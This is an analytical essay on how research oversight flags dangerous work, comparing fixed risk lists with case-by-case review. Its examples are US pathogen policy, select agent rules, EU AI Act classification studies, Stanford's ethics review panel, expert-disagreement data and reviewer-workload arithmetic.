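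A year later, ASM (2026) said it supported robust oversight but that the new policy defined several categories of research broadly. It said shutting them down would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, argued for funding safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. One reasonable answer is that under the 2017 framework, the agencies that funded research also decided which projects to refer, and they referred very few.

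The policy's supporters say that it leaves most science alone. In its announcement, HHS says that the policy preserves the development of vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said in the same announcement that the overwhelming majority of biomedical research provides enormous benefits, and that the framework reserves the highest scrutiny for research that could create extraordinary risks. Before the policy, the campaign group Biosafety Now accused the microbiologists of changing the subject. In an undated post, *More ASM propaganda*, the group argued that the controversy was only ever about *dangerous* gain-of-function research, and that defending gain-of-function work in general is irrelevant.

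The dispute is mainly about how officials apply the word "dangerous." If they apply it strictly, asking each time whether a project could really cause serious harm to society, most of the microbiologists' examples fall outside the rule. If they only match projects to the list of outcomes, as NIH did in 2025, the examples fall inside it. The promise to protect vaccines and treatments doesn't resolve this, because the suspended tuberculosis studies were basic research, looking for targets that might later lead to a drug or vaccine.

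The 2026 policy restores a judging step through the new review body, but it is less certain to reduce self-censorship. A scientist who fears losing five years of federal funding over a wrong answer on a form may choose to study something else, and the review body will not see the abandoned project.

### What the select agent rules cost

Much of the evidence on how a list burdens the people it covers comes from the federal select agent rules on possessing dangerous microbes. These rules do far more than flag, since they require laboratories to register and staff to pass a security assessment. But they apply to a laboratory because its microbe is on a list, so they give some idea of the burden a label can impose.

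Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, explains that the 2005 version applied the same controls to every listed agent, although some could do far more harm than others. The government's biosecurity advisers recommended shortening the list or dividing it into tiers. After a presidential order in 2010, a federal panel picked 13 agents for stricter security. That matched the rules better to the danger of the worst agents, but it did not by itself reduce the duties for the mildest ones.

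A team led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University compared research before and after Congress tightened the rules in 2001 and 2002. The team counted papers per million dollars of US funding and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules didn't cover, as a comparison. CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010) summarised the finding as higher costs but no stifling of research.

| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 |
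|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 |

Output per dollar fell for all three, so something besides the rules contributed to the decline. If output had fallen only as much for anthrax and Ebola as it did for *Klebsiella*, it would have been about 11 and 9 papers per million dollars, respectively. The shortfall is large for anthrax and modest for Ebola.

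Morse is right not to blame all of it on the rules. The study didn't consider what kind of research people were doing, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the cost of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. Universities were also asking scientists to charge more of their salaries to grants. Funding for both fields rose sharply after the anthrax letters of 2001, and it may have paid for buildings and equipment as well as papers. The total number of papers each year rose markedly.

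The surveys Morse collects are similarly mixed. In 2004 and 2005, over 20% of select agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades. Yet in a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the agents should be regulated. New scientists entered the field after 2002, though many didn't stay.

Two scientists, Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, suggested that many curators destroyed their microbe collections when the rules arrived because they didn't want to register. A count of papers would not show such losses. Morse says the evidence is too thin to tell how many collections were lost, or whether some would have closed anyway for lack of money. Taking a microbe off the list later would not restore any destroyed samples.

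### How many systems the AI Act catches

The best-known early figures for AI come from appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), which sorted 106 business systems using drafts of the law that were still under negotiation. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in companies, judged 18% of the systems to be high-risk, 42% to be low-risk, and one to be possibly prohibited. It couldn't classify the other 40%, so the true high-risk share could have been anything from 18% to 58%.

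The high-risk label applied most often in personnel departments, where it covered nine of ten systems. In accounting and finance, seven of ten systems could not be clearly classified, partly because it was unclear whether a company looking for money laundering, as the law required, was acting on behalf of the police. The European Commission's draft guidelines answered that question only three years later.

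Some businesses may have avoided AI uses that would never have been subject to the full duties for high-risk systems. Vendors told appliedAI that companies were very reluctant to use AI if there was any chance it would count as high-risk, while appliedAI's discussions with European institutions suggested that most of the unclear cases could end up in the lower-risk class. The vendors' account is hearsay, reported by an organisation that wants more companies to use AI, and it doesn't include a count of abandoned projects.

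*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a larger study by appliedAI Institute, applied the adopted law to 628 German AI startups and could not classify 69 of them. It rated 25.4% of the other 559 as high-risk, well above the 5% to 15% of AI applications that the European Commission had predicted in 2021. The study concludes that the Commission's estimate doesn't apply to German AI startups, but the Commission estimated a share of applications, while the study measured a share of startups. It counted each startup by its riskiest product, and the startups had 2,451 uses between them, so the share of high-risk uses may be much lower. The study also ignored the exemptions in Article 6(3), which would have removed some systems from the high-risk category. appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, built from classifications made in 2023, leaves out the exemptions too.

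One study sorted systems and the other sorted companies, by different methods, so their results don't show that the final text reduced the unclear share from 40% to 11%. Many of the remaining unclear cases depended on facts that no wording could supply. For instance, whether software that monitors batteries performs a safety function depends on where the customer installs it.

A system classed as high-risk is not necessarily a false alarm. Many of the high-risk startups work in health care and transport, where a fault could injure someone. Neither study tried to estimate how many of the systems would have caused harm without the extra duties, so nobody can say how overbroad the list is.

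The institute's method provides realistic error rates for the base-rate calculation. Five language models voted on each use, and two human reviewers then checked the results. The models flagged all 142 startups that the reviewers ultimately judged high-risk, and wrongly flagged 55 of the other 417, or about 13%. Because high-risk startups were common in this group, 72% of the flags were correct. If the same tool screened 10,000 uses of which 20 were dangerous, it would flag more than 1,300, only 1.5% of them correctly. Even that figure assumes the reviewers were right, and they had seen the models' answers before giving their own.

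People make similar mistakes when they classify systems themselves. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 78 employees of a large industrial company used an online questionnaire to classify AI systems under the final Act. In the first group of 11, several people answered the questions about prohibited practices by imagining how someone might misuse the system, although the questions concerned its intended purpose, and this often led to the wrong classification. Half of those who gave feedback felt confident using the tool on their own. In the second group, 21 of 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. The study doesn't give an overall error rate, but it shows one way a careful person can wrongly flag a harmless system, which is to consider how it might be misused rather than what it is intended for.

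### When a false alarm is cheap

In the base-rate example, the list produces about 36 false alarms for each dangerous use it catches. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. According to the appliedAI Institute, a study for the European Commission estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend between €216,000 and €319,000 in the first year to make one high-risk product comply with the AI Act. Median total funding across the institute's startup risk groups ranged from roughly €1.4 million to €2.4 million. If each false alarm led to €250,000 in unnecessary compliance spending, the list would waste about €9 million for each dangerous use it caught. If a reviewer could clear each false alarm for €100, the total would be less than €4,000.

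The harm from false alarms has to be weighed against the harm from missing a dangerous project. Ebright, quoted by Britschgi, says that a laboratory-made pandemic could kill tens of millions of people and do tens of trillions of dollars in damage. Compared with that, 36 wasted reviews or 36 delayed grants are negligible. But the same reasoning would justify flagging every experiment in microbiology, since a rule that flags everything never misses a dangerous one. False alarms can also do more than cause inconvenience. Tuberculosis killed 1.3 million people in 2024, according to Treatment Action Group, so wrongly stopping a project that would have led to a better drug could lead to deaths too.

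It is more useful to compare the additional dangerous uses caught with the additional false alarms. If the list in the example were widened to catch 19 of the 20 dangerous uses and it flagged 20% of the harmless ones, the five additional catches would bring about 1,500 additional false alarms. That is 300 per catch, compared with 36 before. This may still be worthwhile for engineered viruses, but it would be hard to defend for software that sorts job applications.

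Such calculations need an estimate of how much harm a rule prevents, which is usually the least reliable number. Morse reports that laboratories holding select agents filed no reports of theft between 2004 and 2010, and that one agent was confirmed lost in 3,412 transfers. These figures don't show whether the rules deterred theft or whether few people would have attempted it anyway.

People who favour broad rules can reply that a flag only asks for a second look, which causes little disruption if it is quick. Some regulators are trying to work this way. NIH, for example, plans to pair its broader biosafety rules with less red tape for low-risk research. Anthropic also limits disruption by passing flagged requests to a less capable model, so most users still get an answer. The argument holds where work can continue during the review, or where the decision comes quickly enough that waiting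 does no damage. It fails for the tuberculosis laboratories, whose temporary pause has lasted more than a year. It also depends on having enough reviewers to stay quick when 513 cases arrive instead of 14.

Quick review also doesn't help people who never submit their work. They need clear definitions and published examples to know in advance that a project like theirs is allowed. When Schnitzer and colleagues logged what their 67 unsupervised users clicked on for help, definitions and examples were the most popular, and only 9% opened an expert's contact details.

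## Setting up case-by-case review: who refers and whether reviewers agree

A committee can clear a vaccine study that a list would flag, or stop a dangerous experiment on an unlisted virus, but only if someone refers the project to it. If the decision depends on who sits on the committee, two laboratories that propose the same experiment may get opposite decisions.

### The steps of a review

Since 2020 Stanford University has reviewed AI research proposals case by case, through a panel called the Ethics and Society Review. The panel covers researchers who apply for certain grants, mainly from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe its procedure, which has most of the steps that any such review needs:

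1. Referral: every applicant submits a statement about the project's risks, and HAI sends the panel the proposals it wants to fund.
2. File: the statement sets out the most serious risks to society and explains how the design of the research reduces them.
3. Individual assessment: panel members read the proposal and the statement. In the first year two members read each one, according to Stanford HAI.
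4. Discussion: the panel raises further risks and suggests precautions, and the researchers reply in writing. This takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*.
5. Conditions: in their replies, the researchers commit themselves to particular precautions.
6. Decision: the panel makes a recommendation to HAI, which has the final say on funding.

In other reviews, reviewers decide first and attach conditions afterwards. Most reviews also need follow-up, because a project can change after approval. In US biology, the IRE must review each approved project again every year, but Stanford's outline includes no step after HAI releases the money.

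In one case, researchers proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While preparing their statement, they realised that someone could use it to find poisons. They promised to publicise the intended uses and monitor how people used the tool. The panel asked them to do more because the tool would attract malicious users. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the panel for help. This led the panel to develop its own framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine, according to Stanford HAI (2024).

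A list with an entry for toxicity prediction would also have flagged this project, along with every drug company that uses similar software to check its medicines for side effects.

### Four reviews in seven years

The table shows what happened to the four proposals that HHS reviewed under the 2017 framework for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens.

| Submitted | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
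| 2018 | Frozen since the funding pause of 2014 | Approved with changes |
| 2018 | Frozen since the funding pause of 2014 | Approved with changes |
| 2019 | Partly covered by the framework | Funding only for the parts outside the framework |
| 2024 | Mostly covered by the framework | Not approved |

None of the four projects went ahead as its scientists had proposed, so the reviewers weren't simply approving every proposal. The White House wanted every project to satisfy all eight of its criteria, such as having no safer alternative, but HHS told its reviewers to "consider" them. Epstein notes that this wording seems to let reviewers trade one criterion against another, though it is unclear whether they did. He also reports that the low number of cases surprised people who had helped write the policy.

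It looks even lower beside a survey by Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*. In March and April 2024 they asked biosafety and biosecurity staff across the United States whether their workplace did research that "may generate" enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Of the 361 respondents, 63 said yes, 254 said no and 44 didn't know. Some of the 63 may have shared a workplace, but they came from at least 49 institutions. Only three institutions had submitted such research to HHS.

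Epstein sees two possible explanations. The respondents may have thought the category was much broader than it is, or most of the research may never have reached HHS. The first is plausible because "may generate" a dangerous pathogen is a looser standard than the framework's, which covered only research reasonably expected to do so and exempted vaccine and surveillance work.

Gillum and colleagues add that much of the work may not have needed review because the government wasn't paying for it. They report that 23 of the people who said yes worked for private companies, but their breakdown by sector suggests that about 15 of these worked for private non-profits, which could include universities with federal grants. Private funding therefore probably explains only part of the gap.

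The explanations are also compatible. If nine in ten of the 49 institutions had misunderstood the definition, about five would still have been doing research that fitted it, which is more than the three that submitted any. A misunderstanding would still be a problem, because scientists rely on the same staff to tell them what the rules cover.

A project could go unreviewed because the scientist didn't recognise the danger, or because the funding agency decided that the project didn't qualify, as NIH did with the bat coronavirus work in Wuhan.

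Whether a risky project that the rules don't cover gets reviewed depends partly on where the scientist works. In the same survey, about 45% of those who answered said their workplace reviewed experiments that the 2014 policy on 15 listed agents didn't cover. The figure was 27% at profit-making organisations. It was 20% where one person handled biosafety, compared with 56% where five or more did.

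### Referring one's own work

Most systems leave referral to the person proposing the work, who knows it best but also has the most to lose from a delay. Even an honest person won't refer the work unless the danger occurs to them. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people who work on language technology in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Of the 48 who completed the survey, 77% considered the risk of misuse important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Almost a third took no steps to prevent misuse of their own work.

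Attitudes may have changed since then. But another 208 people started the survey without finishing it, and those who finished were probably more interested in misuse than most of their colleagues. Kaffee and colleagues also showed respondents a one-sentence definition of dual use. A slight majority agreed with it, but most found it too vague and wanted to know things such as what counted as "harmful". Someone who must refer their own work under such a definition has to decide alone what counts as harmful.

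Reviewers can have conflicts of interest too. The members of an IRE usually work for the institution whose research they judge. The 2026 policy excludes members with conflicts of interest, but even a member with no part in the project works for an institution that wants the grant. Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, argues that a committee of scientists may lean towards letting research proceed, whoever employs them, because scientists have a professional interest in advancing knowledge and are under pressure to publish.

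A funding agency has a stake too, because its staff have already selected the project as good science. That is why the 2013 framework for bird flu sent proposals to reviewers above the agency, and the 2026 review body follows the same idea.

Reviewers further from the laboratory still lack some of the knowledge they need. Lev and Samimian-Darash (2014), in *Biosecurity Policy in the US*, argue that scientists can judge the benefits of an experiment, the harm that misuse could do and perhaps the skill it would take, but not how likely misuse is. That depends on whether any group intends it and has the means. Only security and intelligence agencies would have such information, and they are unlikely to share it with many committees. Security officials could tell a committee only whether the risk was high or low, but scientists would probably want to see the reasons before accepting limits on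 their work.

Reviewers therefore have to make educated guesses, and they may clear a project that someone will misuse or stop one that nobody would have misused.

Review can depend less on the proposer if other people are able to raise concerns, for example through an anonymous hotline. In the survey by Gillum and colleagues, respondents rated the effectiveness of their workplace's channels for reporting violations. The average rating was 3.99 out of 5 where the biosafety team had at least five people, and 3.32 where it had one.

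Stanford instead requires a statement from every grant applicant. Bernstein and colleagues wanted to avoid voluntary schemes, which reach only the researchers who choose to take part. Their rule largely removes the referral problem for grants that require the review, but researchers with other funding don't have to go through it.

### How much experts disagree

Referring the right projects to reviewers is useful only if the reviewers' judgments are reliable. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) is one of the few studies that compare several people's reviews of the same cases. In 2021 the researchers recruited 18 experts in biological risk and 49 students to assess real projects from iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms.

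| Project | Intended benefit | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Insects that carry viruses to crops | The viruses kill bacteria that infect the plants | Spreading harmful viruses in the same way |
| Proteins with unusual building blocks | A wider range of protein designs | New toxins, or genetic code that evades DNA screening |
| A fungus that evades cockroaches' immune defences | Pest control | Making other pathogens more dangerous |
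| Bacteria that make psilocybin, a hallucinogen | Cheaper research on mental health treatments | Cheap production of an illegal drug |

No US list covered any of the four projects, so none would have needed a formal review. Participants read a four-to-eight-page file on a project and answered questions adapted from the US government's guide for reviewers. They then rated the overall risk from 1 to 5 and said which of eight measures, ranging from more training to stopping the project, the team should take. Each project was assessed by 8 to 11 experts and 27 to 30 students.

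On two projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five possible points. The study found no sign that experts varied less than students, although with so few experts it could have missed a modest difference. The experts disagreed even more about the field as a whole. Their estimates of how much current synthetic biology research could be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3% to 100%.

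Two experts picked at random agreed on about five of the eight measures, or 60%, which is only slightly more than chance would produce. The experts endorsed an average of only 2.43 measures per project, and two people choosing at random at that rate would agree about 58% of the time, mostly because both would leave out the same measures. Agreement was 81% on whether to modify or stop a project, which few experts wanted, and 53% on the six milder measures.

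Even when experts agree, they may overlook a danger. They gave the cockroach fungus project an average risk rating of only 1.6, and none wanted to stop it. The project resembles the mousepox experiment, which also began as pest control, and the student team had not addressed possible misuse. iGEM regards the project as a near miss and added new rules for such work in 2019.

The students also rated each project before and after working through the government's questions, and their ratings hardly changed on average. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes a better form will produce better judgments. Participants who were excited about a project didn't rate it as any less risky, which is mildly reassuring about bias, but none of them needed the project to go ahead, as a scientist's employer might.

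### What a committee of five might miss

An IRE decides as a group, so Greene and colleagues used the individual answers to estimate how often a group would lack a dissenting view. Two of the eight experts who assessed the insect project wanted to stop it. Suppose that a quarter of all experts would agree and that an institution picks five at random. The chance that none of the five wants to stop the project is then (3/4)^5, or about 24%. For the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight wanted to stop, the chance is (7/8)^5, or about 51%.

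The same assumptions also give the odds of other line-ups:

| Members of five who would stop the project | Insect project | Psilocybin project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 51% |
| One or two | 66% | 47% |
| Three or more | 10% | 2% |

If many institutions considered the same insect project, about a quarter of their committees would start with nobody in favour of stopping it, and a tenth would start with a majority in favour.

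Discussion might not correct this, because groups that already agree tend to become more certain as they talk. Greene and colleagues think this tendency fits anecdotal reports that IREs approve nearly all projects, but the reports would also fit if nearly all the projects were acceptable.

The estimate for the insect project depends on eight people's answers. If the true share of experts who would stop it were 10%, the chance of a committee with no such member would be 59%. If the share were 40%, the chance would be 8%. Institutions also don't choose members at random. They may look for a range of views or pick people who get along. Nobody knows whether the experts who wanted to stop the projects were right.

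A larger committee would help, but it would take more of the reviewers' time. If a quarter of experts favoured stopping a project, a committee would need 11 members to have less than a 5% chance of including none of them.

### Making reviewers more consistent

The study probably overstates how much real committees disagree. Its reviewers worked alone and couldn't ask the project teams questions, and several said they lacked information. iGEM also excludes the most dangerous work, and the researchers chose projects that had already raised concern, so the four projects were neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous.

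Reviewers might agree more about an experiment that makes bird flu spread through the air, although the US advisory board was divided over one of the ferret papers. Greene and colleagues may also have hidden some disagreement by reducing four possible answers about each measure to two.

Part of the variation came from unclear questions. Experts rated the psilocybin project's risk at 1.8 on average and students rated it at 3.5, perhaps because the two groups disagreed about whether making an illegal drug counts as a dual-use danger. One sentence in the instructions could clarify whether it does.

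Greene and colleagues also suggest giving reviewers facts they would otherwise have to guess, such as how often similar projects succeed, what precautions cost and roughly how many people have the skills to misuse the work. Reviewers should also describe the harm they have in mind and how it would come about. Two reviewers who both rate a project at 4 may be worried about different problems, one of which the team may be able to fix easily.

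The easiest remedy is for all members to form their views in private, then present them in full before the debate begins. Otherwise the group may settle on the first opinion it hears or defer to its most senior or confident member.

Better information won't settle how much risk is acceptable. Greene and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which picks a level of risk so low that almost anyone would accept it and requires whatever precautions bring a plant's risk below that level. They admit this would be harder for biological research. A nuclear accident usually involves mechanical failure and human error in one place, whereas misuse of research may happen anywhere, years later, and depends on what malicious people decide to do.

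Where reviewers agree, a fixed rule could replace their judgment. For instance, more than 80% recommended extra security for the psilocybin project, so stronger security could be the default for projects involving mind-altering drugs. Cheap precautions also make agreement less important, since a committee can require a locked freezer without deciding exactly how dangerous its contents are. The study didn't test any of these remedies.

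### Germany's ethics committees

Germany has relied mainly on its research institutions. In 2014 the German Research Foundation, which funds research, and the National Academy of Sciences published joint recommendations on "security-relevant research". Under these recommendations, each institution would write its own ethics rules instead of working from a list of named agents, and a specialised committee would advise on applying the rules. That term isn't limited to biology, so "security-relevant research" can also cover AI research, although Salloch's analysis concerns biomedicine.

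The two organisations also set up a Joint Committee to help institutions carry this out. In 2016 they suggested that existing research ethics committees could do this work. By March 2018, according to Salloch, some institutions had created new committees and others were using their existing ones. Some were still planning, and some had no plans for any internal review. Whether scientists had access to internal review therefore depended on their employer, and evidence of how the committees handled cases was only anecdotal.

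Existing ethics committees are appealing because they already meet and know how to weigh risks against benefits. They typically include a lawyer qualified as a judge, a specialist in medical ethics and three people with a clinical background. But their main job is to protect study participants, and the potential victims of misuse are usually outside the study. Salloch also points out that these committees lack expertise in terrorism and biological warfare and have no established link to the security agencies.

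The German Ethics Council, which advises the parliament and government, proposed a stronger system in the same year. It wanted a legal definition of dual-use research of concern and a national commission that scientists would have to consult. Several members wanted to require a federal authority's approval for such projects. A national commission would reduce the differences between institutions, and its members would be less likely to share an employer with the applicant.

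Salloch favours using both approaches. Committees could advise scientists who notice a danger in their own work, and the law would cover high-risk research. This is sensible, but it doesn't solve the referral problem for projects below the legal threshold, because only scientists who see the danger will ask for advice.

### Results of the Stanford review

Stanford created its panel because ordinary ethics review does not cover most AI research. Under US rules, the boards that protect human research subjects should not consider the long-range effects of applying what a study finds. A project that studies an algorithm instead of people may get no ethics review.

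In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It sent all the large-grant proposals and 29% of the seed-grant proposals back to the researchers at least once, about 16 in total. The most common concerns were harm to minority groups, failure to include the people affected, misuse, and unrepresentative data.

In a survey afterwards, 58% of the researchers said that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Because the sample was small, the margin of error on the 58% runs from 37% to 77%. Among those whose proposals the panel had sent back, the figure was 67%, according to The Stanford Daily. Researchers who hope for another grant have some reason to speak well of the process, although people from outside the panel and the funding programme conducted the interviews that accompanied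 the survey. The answers can't show whether the changes prevented any harm.

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, involving over 250 researchers and $67 million in funding. Stanford HAI reports that concerns about bias arose in 80% of HAI's projects and concerns about deliberate misuse in 61%. If every concern about misuse counted as a flag, the panel would flag most of the proposals it reviews. A high flag rate matters less here than it would for a regulator, because a flag usually leads to a conversation and a few written commitments. When no feasible precaution is enough for the risk, the panel explains to the researchers why the benefits don't seem to outweigh the risks, and it informs HAI.

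The panel looks at each technology in the setting where people will use it. When it reviewed a project on diagnosing certain cancers, for instance, the discussion turned to how insurance companies might use the tool to deny claims.

Stanford's panels could have the same problems as the US biology committees. Panel members, applicants and HAI all belong to the same university. If only a quarter of experts would notice a danger, two randomly chosen readers would both miss it 56% of the time. Stanford reduces that risk by first asking the researchers to list the dangers themselves and by drawing panel members from fields as different as anthropology, medicine and computer science.

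Researchers outside the grant process have also asked the panel for advice, and its staff have begun to extend the review to other areas of engineering and technology. Stanford HAI still requires the review for its own grants. Every application to its *2026 Seed Grants* call for proposals, which closed on 18 August 2026, goes through both a scientific review and an ethics and society review.

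## How many cases reviewers can handle

Stanford's panel reviewed about 160 AI proposals in roughly four years. Suppose the company in the earlier base-rate example checks 10,000 uses every month, so its list produces 513 flags. The company can work out how many reviewers it would need before deciding to send them every flag.

### Counting the reviewers

To work out how many reviewers it needs, the company multiplies the flags per month by the hours each case takes, then divides by the hours a reviewer has for casework. If a case takes 12 hours of reviewer time in total and a reviewer has 120 hours a month after meetings, training and leave, 513 flags a month require 513 × 12 ÷ 120, or about 51 reviewers. If a committee of five handled every case and each member spent 12 hours on it, the company would need about 257 people.

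With 40 reviewers, the company finishes 400 cases a month and the queue grows by 113. After a year, 1,356 cases are waiting, and a new case waits about 3.4 months for review. The wait passes three months during the eleventh month. By comparison, the 2026 US policy on pathogens gives its review body 90 days to complete its entire recommendation.

If flagged uses have to stop while they wait for review, hundreds of harmless projects are delayed by months. If they can continue, about 37 dangerous uses are running unreviewed by the end of the year, assuming reviewers take cases in order of arrival.

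Forty reviewers could keep up if they spent 9.4 hours on each case instead of 12, and reviewers with a growing queue may well start doing that even if nobody decides they should. The company could also reword its list to flag 3.9% of harmless uses instead of 5%, which would reduce the work by as much as 11 more reviewers could handle.

Hiring just enough people is risky too. A team of 52 can finish 520 cases a month, only seven more than arrive on average. If one month brings 550 flags, the extra 30 cases take more than four months to clear. A team of 60 could finish all 550 in the same month.

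| Dangerous uses flagged | Harmless uses flagged | Flags a month | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 24 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 1% | 114 | 11.4 |
| 70% | 5% | 513 | 51.3 |
| 70% | 10% | 1,012 | 101.2 |
| 95% | 20% | 2,015 | 201.5 |

Widening the list to catch 95% of dangerous uses (bottom row) flags five more dangerous uses a month and requires 150 more reviewers.

The 12-hour and 120-hour figures are assumptions, which a company can replace by timing its first 20 or 30 cases. At 12 hours each, Microsoft's roughly 450 sensitive-use cases in a year would keep about four people busy, so full review of every case is practical at that scale.

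### When a written rule pays for itself

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of law, examines when it is worth settling a question in advance. A speed limit is a rule because its content is fixed before anyone drives. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed leaves an official to decide what it means after the event, which makes it a standard. A fixed list works like a rule, while case-by-case review applies a standard, although reviewers may do so before the use begins.

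Rules typically take more effort to write, since somebody has to work out the answers beforehand. Standards tend to take more effort to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the officials who judge them. Since a rule or standard is written once but applied in every case, rules take less effort overall when cases are frequent.

If a rule costs R to write and r per case, *n* cases cost R + r*n*. A standard that costs S to write and s per case comes to S + s*n*. The rule is cheaper when the number of cases is above

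(R − S) ÷ (s − r).

Suppose a detailed list costs $2 million to write and $500 per case to apply, while general criteria cost $200,000 to write and $20,000 per case to apply. The two approaches cost the same at about 92 cases ($1,800,000 ÷ $19,500), and the list is cheaper above that number.

| Cases | Total cost with the rule | Total cost with the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2,002,000 | $280,000 |
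| 92 | $2,046,000 | $2,040,000 |
| 93 | $2,046,500 | $2,060,000 |
| 513 | $2,256,500 | $10,460,000 |

At these prices, writing a detailed rule for the four proposals HHS reviewed in seven years would have cost more than it saved. The company with 513 flags a month would recover the cost of its list in under a week.

The break-even point depends heavily on the inputs. If reviewers publish their decisions and later reviewers rely on them, the cost of applying the standard might fall to $5,000 per case, and the rule would then need 400 cases to pay for itself. If the rule goes out of date and needs rewriting at full cost every two years, it has to break even within each two-year period.

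Kaplow also counts the costs to the people who have to obey. All 10,000 users in the example need to know whether the rule covers them, including the 9,487 whom nobody flags. If they can get the answer from a list in an hour but need a lawyer to interpret a standard, the extra expense could easily outweigh the reviewers' salaries. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out at little cost what it requires.

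The calculation's main limitation is its assumption that the cases resemble each other. Suppose that 300 of the 513 flagged uses are hiring tools and the other 213 have little in common. A rule for hiring tools would pay for itself within the first month. But each of the other uses would need its own $2 million rule, which would decide only one case, so the company would still need about 21 reviewers for those.

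The formula also leaves out the cost of mistakes. If the rule gets one more case in 50 wrong than reviewers would, and the average mistake costs $1 million, mistakes add $20,000 per case. That is more than the $19,500 the rule saves, so it never pays for itself, however many cases there are. Mistakes about hiring software probably cost much less than $1 million, while a mistake about an engineered virus could cost far more.

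### The people who review biology

The US rules on dangerous research have relied on the judgment of people inside institutions, and often there are few of them. In the 2024 survey by Gillum and colleagues, 392 respondents said how many biosafety or biosecurity practitioners worked at their institution. Nineteen said none, and 149 said one or two.

| Practitioners at the institution | Respondents | Does research covered by the 15-agent policy | Does research that may generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens |
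|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 14% | 4% |
| 2 | 81 | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 45 | 21% | 14% |
| 4 | 42 | 43% | 24% |
| 5 or more | 137 | 56% | 32% |

The survey counted people rather than institutions, and a large team can send in several answers. The share of institutions with only one or two practitioners may therefore be higher than the survey suggests.

The larger teams are mostly where the riskier research is, which is somewhat reassuring. But larger teams may also be better at recognising such research, and some of the 86% of one-person offices that reported none may have failed to notice it. The survey can't separate these explanations.

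Even these numbers overstate the staff available to look for misuse. Most respondents work mainly on biosafety (preventing accidents) rather than biosecurity (preventing theft and deliberate misuse). Of the 295 who described how they divided their time, 205 spent about three-quarters or more of it on biosafety and only 17 spent that much on biosecurity.

Money was also short. On a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), academic respondents rated financial support at 2.87 for overseeing select agents, 2.13 for dual-use research of concern and 1.83 for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, the category that needed the most judgment. Gillum and colleagues note that the select agent programme is required by law, which may explain its higher score. They warn that biosafety officers may not be able to give dual-use research and enhanced pathogens as much attention, and that the pressure could become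 overwhelming if all these policies became law. The survey predates the 2026 policy, which widened the screening.

A draft policy that NIH published on 19 August 2026 would also widen the range of research that Institutional Biosafety Committees review. The guidelines it would replace concern recombinant or synthetic genetic material (material that scientists have combined or built). The draft also covers natural microbes that cause human disease, toxins, and prions (misfolded proteins that cause some brain diseases). An institution that receives any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its research of this kind, whoever paid for it.

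To make room, NIH proposes to divide oversight among the federal government, the institution and the individual investigator. A committee that gains 60 projects a year under the wider scope would have to pass 60 low-risk ones to investigators to keep its workload level. Whether that happens depends on where NIH draws the lines between the tiers. NIH asked for comments on those lines by 19 October. It also asked whether risk groups, which rank organisms by danger, are still a useful starting point when scientists modify an organism's genes. The new rules would apply six months after the final version.

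### Letting a form or a model sort first

A quick first screening can also reduce reviewers' workload by sending them only some of the cases. In biology, Vennis, Schaap and colleagues developed a web questionnaire called the Dual-Use Quickscan for the Netherlands Biosecurity Office (*Dual-Use Quickscan*, 2021). Researchers answer 15 questions about their own work, such as whether it is likely to make an organism more transmissible or could contribute to economic harm through misuse. If every answer is no, dual-use problems are unlikely but still possible. If any answer is yes or "unknown", the researcher should talk to an adviser on biological risk.

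The form takes little of the adviser's time for each project it clears, but a single yes is enough for a referral, so even a low error rate per question can cause many needless referrals. If a researcher with a harmless project has a 5% chance of wrongly answering yes or "unknown" to each of the 15 questions, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%. With a 1% chance per question, it is 14%. Real errors would tend to cluster in the same projects, which would lower these figures. Nobody can check the figures against actual use, because the site doesn't store answers, for security reasons.

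A language model could sort AI uses by reading a description of each one. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested an AI system that assigns a product to one of four risk levels under the EU's AI Act, based on its domain, input data, intended use and other details. The system's F1 scores were 0.87 for prohibited uses and 0.85 for high-risk ones, out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of relevant uses caught. The two lower levels, "limited" and "minimal", were hard to tell apart, and the choice often depended on keywords. That matters less for a flagging system, which would probably let both pass.

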